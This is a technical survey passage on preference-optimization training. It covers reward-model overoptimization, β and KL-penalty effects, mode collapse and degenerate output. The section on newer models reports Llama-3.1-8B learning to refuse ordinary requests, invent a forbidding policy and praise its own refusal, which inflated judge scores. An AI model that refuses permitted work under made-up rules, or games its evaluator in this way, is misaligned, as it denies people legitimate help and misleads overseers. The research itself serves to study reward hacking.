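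A replication could separate the effect of changing β from the effect of training time by comparing three groups of 400-step runs: β = 0.01 throughout, β = 0.02 throughout, and a switch from 0.02 to 0.01 halfway. All three would need the same reference model, data order and learning-rate schedule. If the switched runs ended up worse at logic than both constant groups, the change in β would be the likely cause. A fourth group could test recovery by starting at a β that causes collapse and then raising it.

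Five seeds are too few, because a paired t-test would need about 17 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on logic half as large as the one Pollanen measured. The runs are short, so using 17 seeds would be practical.

The test questions need the biggest change. Each ability should have hundreds of them, and the models should write answers as well as rank fixed ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards separately from those that changed the other way. In an average, these changes can cancel out. For example, Mistral tended to improve on one of its two syllogism questions as it got worse on the other, with a correlation of −0.71 across the sweep.

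## How do overoptimization curves turn down?

As training moves a model away from its reference, true quality usually rises and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. The decline is smooth when plotted against KL divergence but can look abrupt when plotted against β, because each halving of β can multiply the KL divergence by four or more.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization takes more human judgements than researchers can afford, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as better. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with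 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The model's weights don't change, and the KL divergence follows from $n$ alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This comes to 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty in most runs.

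One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the gold model also makes mistakes, so clear trends appear only in averages across prompts.

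### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, counting the starting model's score as zero. Two simple formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-c\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-c\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $c$ how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Each method has its own values. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak:

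| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | $a-2cd$ | $a-c-c\log d$ |
| Position of the peak | $d=a/(2c)$ | $d=e^{a/c-1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $a^2/(4c)$ | $c\,e^{a/c-1}$ |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak's KL | 7.4 times the peak's KL |

Suppose that best-of-n peaks at 1,000 answers. Then $d$ is 2.43 at the peak and $a/c$ is 4.86. Sampling 60,000 answers raises $d$ to 3.16, where the formula still gives 91% of the peak gain. Losing the entire gain would take about 50 billion answers per prompt.

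Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near $d=0$ because its slope is infinite there.

Curves for larger reward models turn down later. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, while $c$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. The KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on $a/c$, so a small decrease in $c$ can raise it a lot. If $a/c$ is 3, cutting $c$ by 10% nearly doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the peak gain by about a quarter.

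More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data four times made no difference. A larger language model did not delay the peak, which came at almost the same KL divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, but not at the lengths that optimization reaches. They also prove that random error alone can't cause the downturn if quality is normally distributed and the proxy equals quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. In that case, quality always rises with the proxy score, but more slowly than the score itself.

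### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning runs with several strengths of KL penalty. All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, but a stronger penalty made a run settle at an earlier point on it. A stronger penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

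A regularization penalty can keep a model from going past the peak, but only if the developer sets it strong enough. Stopping the run early would work as well, but with a penalty the model can stay near one KL divergence while training continues, so the stopping time matters less.

In *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao, posting as leogao, was less confident in this result than in the paper's other main results because it depended on the training settings, though it also appeared in other environments. One possible explanation for the result is that runs with a stronger penalty need many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and those extra steps may do some harm.

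Other methods raised the curve in later experiments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty controls how far a model moves but not in which direction. The paper's method instead suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable. On Pythia 1B, it reached a higher peak gold reward than any KL penalty strength tested. The reference resets in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* also raised true reward.

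A KL penalty can also do harm when training is already reducing reward hacking. In one such experiment in *Wrong the Same Way*, raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the stronger penalty pulled the model back towards the reference model's mix of correct and flawed answers.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used roughly ten times as much KL as best-of-n in these experiments, according to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be far too strict or too loose for another.

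### The same hump without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet its quality curves have a similar shape. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses, which differ in when they stop pushing the preference margin Δ up:

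- DPO never stops.
- SLiC stops once βΔ reaches 1.
- IPO aims for βΔ = 1 and pushes the margin back down if it overshoots.

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the ones in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. The same pattern appeared with DPO and SLiC on a newer model, Gemma2-2b, trained on a different dataset.

Performance often began to fall early. Runs with a small β, which lets the model move further from the reference model, did best after about a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. With about 92,000 pairs in batches of 128, a quarter of a pass is about 180 updates. The learning rate warmed up over the first 150, so these runs peaked soon after warmup ended. The timing is approximate because the researchers tested only a few checkpoints per run. They also used 256 prompts, which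 gives each win rate near 50% a standard error of about 3 points.

Model size made a large difference. The 1B model moved furthest from its reference at the same settings, scored worst and began to overoptimize almost at once. The 6.9B model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model delayed the peak, but a larger language model did not. A DPO model also serves as its own reward model, so enlarging it improves both, and the result is consistent with their finding about reward models.

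Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a hump but don't determine its exact form. Neither formula can hold far past the peak, since both fall without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

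According to the paper, the curves turn down because preference data do not determine how much probability a model gives to unseen answers, even when the preferences conflict. Suppose a dataset contains two judgements about answers A and B, one in favour of each. The DPO loss is lowest when training changes both probabilities by the same factor. A model that gives each answer half the time can satisfy this, but so can one that gives an unseen answer C almost every time. In a small simulated task with one preference pair, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

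Weaker models relied more on answer length as a shortcut, but a version of DPO that penalizes length still overoptimized.

### From a hump in KL to a cliff in β

How steep the decline looks against β depends on how fast KL divergence grows as β falls. For the optimal model, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give an exact answer. Writing $t=1/\beta$,

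$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{dt}=t\,\mathrm{Var}_t(r)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_t(r)$ is the variance of the reward among the answers that the optimal model gives at that β. If this variance stays at a constant value $v$, integrating gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{v}{2\beta^2}$$

Halving β then quadruples the KL divergence and doubles $d$. If $u$ is the best β divided by the β in use, the quality curves, as a share of peak gain, are $u(1-\log u)$ for reinforcement learning and $2u-u^2$ for the quadratic.

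The table compares these shares with the AlpacaEval 2 sweep by Liu, Liu and Cohan, where each gain is the improvement over the model before DPO.

| β relative to the best β | Reinforcement learning curve | Quadratic curve | Tulu-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 33% | 19% | – | 74% |
| 5 times | 52% | 36% | 45% | 66% |
| 2.5 times | 77% | 64% | 74% | – |
| 2 times | 85% | 75% | – | 98% |
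| the same | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| half | 61% | 0% | −33% | 55% |
| a quarter | −155% | −800% | degenerate | – |

A smooth rise and fall in performance as KL grows can therefore produce the pattern seen in β sweeps, without any abrupt change inside the model. Reducing a high β tenfold improves performance gradually, and halving it once or twice more can erase that improvement.

The predicted curves match real models only roughly. Above its best β, Tulu-2 roughly follows the curves, but below it, Tulu-2 falls faster than either curve. Mistral changes less than predicted above its best β. The true best β may lie between the tested values, which would shift every row. The formulas predict only a score, so they don't show whether a model with a large negative gain writes bad answers or broken text.

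The width of the band depends on the growth rate. Suppose KL divergence grows in proportion to $1/\beta^p$. On the reinforcement learning curve, the whole gain disappears when β is $e^{2/p}$ times smaller than its best value:

| Growth of KL as β falls | Reduction in β that removes the whole gain |
|---|---|
| $1/\beta$ | 7.4 times |
| $1/\beta^2$ | 2.7 times |
| $1/\beta^4$ | 1.6 times |

As β decreases, KL divergence can grow more slowly in real runs than it does for the optimal model. In Kruzhilov's Qwen3-4B sweep, it was roughly proportional to $1/\beta$ between β = 0.075 and 0.005, which would make the band fairly wide.

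The KL divergence can also grow much faster as β falls, because the reward variance jumps when a rare flaw takes over at the two-answer threshold. With a one-in-a-million flaw, the divergence rises from about 1 to 12 nats while β falls by a factor of only 1.4. If quality falls smoothly against KL but steeply against β, much of the apparent cliff comes from plotting it against β.

### Do the curves hold for newer models?

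Tests in 2026 reproduced the hump with much larger gold models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate its scores. They then trained three language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these smaller judges. Most reached the highest possible score from the judge used in training, while the gold score rose and then fell sharply. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, as Gao and colleagues had found. A KL penalty did not prevent the fall.

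When the smaller judges learned to reason before scoring, using the gold judge's reasoning as examples, the gold score kept rising throughout training instead of turning down. But the answers had not become good. Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it and add a note praising the refusal. Both the gold judge and GPT-4.1, which judges a separate benchmark called Arena-Hard-V2, gave these answers high scores. On that benchmark's creative writing prompts, the model scored 89.6%, just below the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3. A gold score that keeps rising therefore doesn't prove that the answers are good, since training can exploit the gold judge too.

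Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the best gain from best-of-n sampling. They also reweighted sampled answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, which approximates the optimal model without training it. Their theory puts the largest achievable gain at roughly

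$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;\mathrm{KL})}$$

Beyond a KL divergence of about $\log M$, further optimization can't help and may do harm. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit by at most about 0.7 nats, so safety improves very slowly with data. Extra data also helps slowly in the construction by Huang, Zhan and colleagues.

The measured peaks fit the predicted dependence on data well. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth with $M$ more strongly than they support the square root. Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model against the proxies, and reinforcement learning may use its KL budget differently.

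Choi and colleagues try to predict the curve before any optimization, from items that several people have rated. Their formula has the same quadratic shape as the best-of-n curve:

$$\text{gain}\approx A\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}+B\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The first coefficient is $\sqrt2$ times the covariance between quality and proxy score, divided by the proxy's standard deviation. The second, $B$, depends on whether quality keeps rising among items with extreme proxy scores. A negative $B$ means returns are starting to diminish. The method predicted gains on new items better than the first term alone, but only up to 0.1 nats. In a small DPO experiment, the actual gain was about half the calculated gain. Extending the parabola to find a collapse point would go far beyond what Choi and colleagues tested.

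### Heavy-tailed errors and a missing hump

If reward errors are heavy-tailed, a model may reach a high proxy reward without a large KL divergence, which would violate an assumption behind all these curves. Kwa and colleagues prove this with a simple strategy in which the model behaves like the reference almost all the time and very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward.

For example, suppose the chance of a reward above $s$ is $1/s^2$, so one answer in a million scores above 1,000. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. One answer in a trillion scores above a million. Giving one of those in every 100,000 answers also raises the average by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of just 0.00015 nats. If the chance were $e^{-s}$ instead, which is a light tail, the KL divergence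 would be about 10 nats in both cases.

In both heavy-tailed cases, nearly all the answers still come from the reference model, so quality doesn't rise and then fall. There is also no optimal model, because the total $Z(x)$ in its formula is infinite at every β. Limiting the reward can fix this.

Current reward models don't seem to behave this way. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 outputs of Llama 2 with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found a roughly normal distribution. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The most overrated text from their search would also make a poor exploit, because producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02. These tests covered two reward models from 2024 or earlier, and they measured the tail of the reward rather than of the error.

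Heavy-tailed errors alone explain why optimization might achieve nothing, but not why it would make a model worse than before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these outcomes the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. They prove that the tail of the error determines which one occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality and finds that the dependence between them also matters. In one of its examples, the largest errors tend to occur where quality is lowest, so selecting for a high score selects bad outcomes. To predict a collapse, a developer would therefore need to know how bad the most overrated answers are, as well as how large the errors can get.

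## Is loss of diversity the same failure as broken text?

Loss of diversity and broken text are different failures. A model can lose diversity and stay fluent, or write different nonsense each time, and experiments have produced both cases. The two failures can also occur together, as when a model repeats one token in reply to every prompt. No published study appears to have measured both in a single β sweep, so the order in which they appear as β falls is partly guesswork.

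### Why the best possible model may have only one answer

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the training objective itself often causes mode collapse, because its exact solution puts nearly all the probability on one answer. In those cases, better data or a better optimizer would not prevent the collapse.

Suppose a user asks for a bakery name, and the reference model suggests each of three names with equal probability. Their rewards are 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. All three names are good, and the small differences in reward are accurate. The last column gives the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the probability that two sampled answers are the same.

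| β | Best name | Second | Third | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2.0 |
| 0.02 | 92% | 8% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 1.01 |

Variety disappears here even though no answer is flawed and the reward has no errors. The loss is gradual because the best name isn't rare at the start, so it has no threshold to cross.

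If the better answer starts out rarer, lowering β increases variety at first but then reduces it. In a simulation with two good answers, GX-Chen and colleagues set the rewards to 0.75 and 1.0 and the reference log-probabilities to about −4.05 and −5.95. By the two-answer formula, the answers are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or 0.132, and in the simulation the more likely answer did change between β = 0.15 and 0.10. By the same formula, the better answer's share of the two answers' combined probability rises from 13% in the reference model to 50% at β = 0.132 and 96% at β = 0.05.

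As with ties in program-checked rewards, lowering β does not change the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards. To test this, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either. Most runs earned nearly the full reward, but across a range of β values, all but one ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

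The optimal solution would have kept the starting ratio, so it can't fully explain this result. A few runs apparently settled on the less likely answer. Chance probably contributed, because training reinforces whichever answer the model happens to sample more often.

### Correcting the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It takes all sampled answers whose reward reaches a chosen threshold and picks the one most probable under the reference model as an anchor, $z$. Each answer $y$ above the threshold then receives the reward

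$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second term exactly offsets the answer's rarity, so the optimal model gives all the good answers the same probability. At β = 0.1, an answer 100 times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of 0.46.

With MARA, many runs of the number task gave 1 and 2 almost equally often. The gain was less clear on open-ended chat prompts, where the average number of distinct ideas in ten answers rose from 3.9 to 4.1, which is within the margin of error. A separate reward model also scored these answers higher.

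*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing that outcome. The training target is then a distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so the KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

Researchers disagree about how much the type of penalty matters. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that alternatives to the usual KL divergence are a neglected way to preserve diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the optimum can still contain only one answer when the direction of the KL penalty is reversed, and they consider the rewards, the reference probabilities and β more important.

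MARA gives rarer answers a larger bonus, so if the reward model scores a rare piece of nonsense above the threshold, the optimal model will produce it as often as a good answer.

### A fix for variety that broke the text

An earlier attempt to preserve variety did produce unreadable text. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, wanted a model to give answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. If 60% of people prefer tea to coffee, the model should suggest tea 60% of the time. Under a KL penalty, the optimal odds are instead

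$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{tea})}{\pi^*(\text{coffee})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{tea})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{coffee})}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model suggests tea only 1% of the time. The trained model would then suggest it 1.5% of the time at β = 1, 37% at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.05. Only β = 0.081 matches the 60% of people who prefer tea, and another prompt would need a different value. A large β preserves the reference model's bias, while a small one produces a model that almost never suggests coffee, which a minority prefer.

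Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when a model almost completely ignores a minority preference. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, one answer often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, although the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length were partly responsible, since a longer answer's probability is the product of more token probabilities. The result is weak evidence that opinions had disappeared, because a short and a long answer can express the same view.

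Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for improbable answers:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so its probabilities match the preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty achieves this, except versions with extra terms that don't change the optimum.

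In practice, the trained models were poor at writing natural sentences. Perplexity reached 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under standard training. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.2 compared with 5.5.

The likely cause is that there are so many meaningless strings. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. If the reward model scored every meaningless string 100 points below a good answer, each would be about $10^{43}$ times less likely than the good answer, but together they would still be far more probable.

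In this test, the model produced broken text under an objective that rewards variety. Xiao and colleagues didn't count distinct answers, so we can only infer greater variety from the objective.

They fixed the problem by giving the bonus only to answers whose probability under the reference model exceeds a cutoff, and keeping the KL penalty for the rest. The resulting models wrote natural text and matched the reward model's preferences more closely than models trained the standard way. Their KL divergence from those preferences was 1.57 instead of 2.23 for Llama-2-7B, and 0.68 instead of 1.16 for OPT-1.3B. The reference model can therefore bias a model's choice among good answers and still be needed to prevent nonsense.

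### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Mode collapse can also begin before preference training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, the model family that collapsed at β = 0.002 in the sweep by Dutulescu and colleagues. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured four things:

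- the number of distinct word sequences, compared with the number expected by chance
- semantic distance, the average difference in meaning between answers, based on a model that turns sentences into vectors
- how often answers contradict one another
- the effective number of answers with different meanings.

The Think and Instruct lineages both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. Think's SFT uses 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models. Instruct starts from Think's SFT model and continues training on more varied data. A third lineage, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic distance remains after each stage.

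| Lineage | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

DPO removed 11% of Think's remaining variety and 37% of Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's answers were already so alike that DPO had little left to remove. On a few maths and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased variety.

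Think's reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, and RL-Zero kept almost all its variety, so removing the penalty doesn't always cause mode collapse. But RL-Zero solved only 50–61% of GSM8K maths problems, compared with Think's 93%, and may have kept its variety because training changed it less.

The text did not break down as variety fell. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both main lineages, yet a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's wording became more varied as its stories became more alike (its score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80), so a developer who measured only wording would have missed the mode collapse.

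Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone. Greater similarity among correct answers explained less than 10% of the decline on HumanEval's coding problems, 57–64% in maths and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. This narrowing makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points, but Think's by only 0.4.

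### Fine-tuning can also restore variety

The large loss of diversity during SFT seems to conflict with *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, in which Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small language models on people's survey answers and, separately, on programs written by people. They divided the average similarity between two samples from the model by the average similarity between two samples from the human data. A ratio above 1 means the model has too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means too much.

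Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on the surveys. On the programs, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. More training data moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. If $C$ is the probability that two samples match, Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$|C_{\text{model}}-C_{\text{data}}|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})}$$

The bound is loose when the data are very diverse. If the data contain 100 equally likely answers and the KL divergence is 0.01 nats, the bound guarantees only about nine effective answers, although the model would have to keep about 96.

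The two sets of results are compatible if SFT moves a model towards the level of variety in its training data. Survey answers from many people are varied, while Think's examples came from only two teachers. DPO has no comparable target because its loss depends on the relative probabilities of two answers, not on how often each should appear.

The ratio also can't detect broken output. When comparing programs, Skobelev and colleagues included only those that a parser could read, so a model could match human variety and still write many unusable programs.

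### Choosing pairs that reward variety

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO; Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss, with β = 0.1, but changes the training pairs. DivPO samples many answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. The preferred answer in each pair is the most unusual of the high-scoring ones, and the rejected answer is the most typical of the low-scoring ones.

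In one test, researchers prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person's name, birthplace and occupation in JSON format, and sampled 10,000 answers. To measure variety, they divided the number of different names by the number of valid answers, did the same for cities and occupations, and averaged the three ratios.

| Method | Variety | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
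| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Online DPO nearly eliminated invalid answers but cut variety by almost two-thirds compared with the starting model. That comparison is not quite fair, because the starting model gave fewer than half as many valid answers, and repeats become more common as a sample grows. But the online run also had much less variety than the other DPO run, which gave nearly the same number of valid answers.

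DivPO improved both measures, but Lanchantin and colleagues also included pairs of valid and invalid answers to protect quality. Xiao and colleagues likewise needed a separate safeguard to keep the output usable.

Pushing harder for variety gradually lowers quality. In another test, models listed five words for a story title, and a setting ρ controlled how far below the top score an answer could fall and still count as high-scoring. At ρ = 10%, the model trained with DivPO used 34 different words across 16 answers and beat the starting model 84% of the time, about as often as the model trained with DPO did. At ρ = 30%, it used 54 words and won 68% of comparisons with the starting model. At ρ = 50%, it used 72 words and won 40%.

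### Which failure comes first as β falls?

Variety probably declines gradually on average across prompts, as in the bakery example. Even where rare answers take over abruptly, the threshold would differ from prompt to prompt, which would smooth the average.

Experiments provide little direct evidence. The number-picking runs collapsed at almost every β tested, so they can't be used to locate a threshold. Lanchantin and colleagues varied β for DPO in the five-word task and plotted reward against variety. But they gave a reward of zero to any answer of the wrong length, so a low average reward could come from format failures or from poorly chosen words.

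Loss of variety usually comes before broken text, because ordinary post-training removes much of the variety while the text stays fluent. But it isn't necessarily an early stage of degeneration. Think lost most of its variety during SFT, where β plays no role, and still became a capable model.

A low β can cause both failures, and variety can then be a misleading guide to quality. Take the earlier example with a plain answer, a better one and a rare flawed one that the reward model overrates. The effective number of answers changes as follows:

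| β | Effective number of answers | Share of flawed answers |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1.02 | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 1.93 | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.75 | 69% |
| 0.025 | 1.00 | 99.998% |

Variety drops while the better answer takes over, recovers as the flawed answer replaces it, and then drops again. A developer who tracked only variety would see an apparent improvement between β = 0.1 and 0.05, just as most of the answers became flawed.

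A β sweep could show whether loss of diversity or broken text appears first in real models. Researchers would sample 16 answers per prompt from every run, then measure the semantic distance between answers separately from the share that are repetitive, nearly empty or incoherent.

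## What happens inside the model before its text breaks down?

In the best-documented cases, training shifts the model's internal state by nearly the same amount at every position. The shift raises the score of one token until the model writes little else, while ranking accuracy stays high. This evidence comes mostly from a loss that pushes much harder than ordinary DPO, so the shift may not explain why DPO models collapse at small β.

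### Where the lost probability goes

During DPO, the better answer often becomes less probable along with the worse one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is often harmless, because the probability can go to answers that mean the same thing. But when they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more probable. In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals over harmful answers, and its refusal rate on unsafe prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

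The two answers fall together because they share the same weights. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out how one DPO update changes each log-probability. If $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the gradients of the better and worse answers' log-probabilities, then

$$\delta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\approx C\left(\|u_w\|^2-u_w\cdot u_l\right),\qquad \delta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\approx C\left(u_w\cdot u_l-\|u_l\|^2\right)$$

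where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate and β. Suppose the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the dot product is 5. The better answer then changes by $-C$ and the worse one by $-4C$. Both lose probability, but the margin still grows by $3C$.

Similar answers tend to have similar gradients, which makes the dot product large. Razin and colleagues turned this into a similarity score based on the model's internal states. On UltraFeedback, training on subsets of pairs with higher scores always lowered the better answers' probability more. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers also prevented the loss of refusals. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* attributes much of the fall in probability to a few tokens in each answer.

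Ren and Sutherland (2024) explain in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that pushing one token down raises the raw score, or logit, of every other token in proportion to its own current probability. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 that pushes token D down.

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% |
| B | 20% | 14% |
| C | 9% | 6% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% |

D loses less than 1 point, but A gains 10, mostly from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this squeezing. In one of their DPO experiments, the total log-probability of the model's own top choices at each position rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes, while the other answers they tracked became less likely. They suggest that this peaked distribution makes repeated phrases more common.

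Squeezing gets stronger as the token being pushed down becomes less likely, so *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) predicts that it will intensify late in DPO. Remedies include *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which weakens the push against worse answers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* finds that these pushes grow fastest in directions of high curvature, and targets those directions instead.

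Squeezing shifts probability toward tokens that were already likely, so it doesn't explain why a model would start repeating a token to which it previously assigned almost no probability.

### A model that writes only "textt"

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports models that do this. For a pair of answers, its main loss is SimPO without the target margin γ, which compares the answers' average log-probabilities per token. For longer lists, the loss trains the model to rank the best answer above the rest, then the second best above those that remain, and so on. The main experiments used 5,383 lists of four driving decisions, ranked by how serious their physical consequences would be. Most of these experiments set β to 0.12.

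After 504 steps, Llama-2-7B picked the best decision in 99.5% of unseen lists, but 96% of its text samples were degenerate, and most of those repeated the meaningless token "textt". Li and colleagues fed the model worse answers, compared its next-token probabilities with those of the starting model, and found that 89% of the probability lost by other tokens had moved to "textt".

They repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, for up to six times as many steps, and 14 of the models collapsed. The table shows some of the results, with training length given as a multiple of 504 steps.

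| Starting model | Training length | Lost probability taken by one token | Degenerate samples | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1× | 89% | 96% | "textt" |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1× | 88% | 18% | ".scalablytyped" |
| OLMo-3-7B | 3× | 94% | 96% | a quotation mark and line breaks |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3× | 27% | 80% | forms of "collision" |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6× | 90% | 21% | "contador" |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6× | 44% | 11% | nothing |

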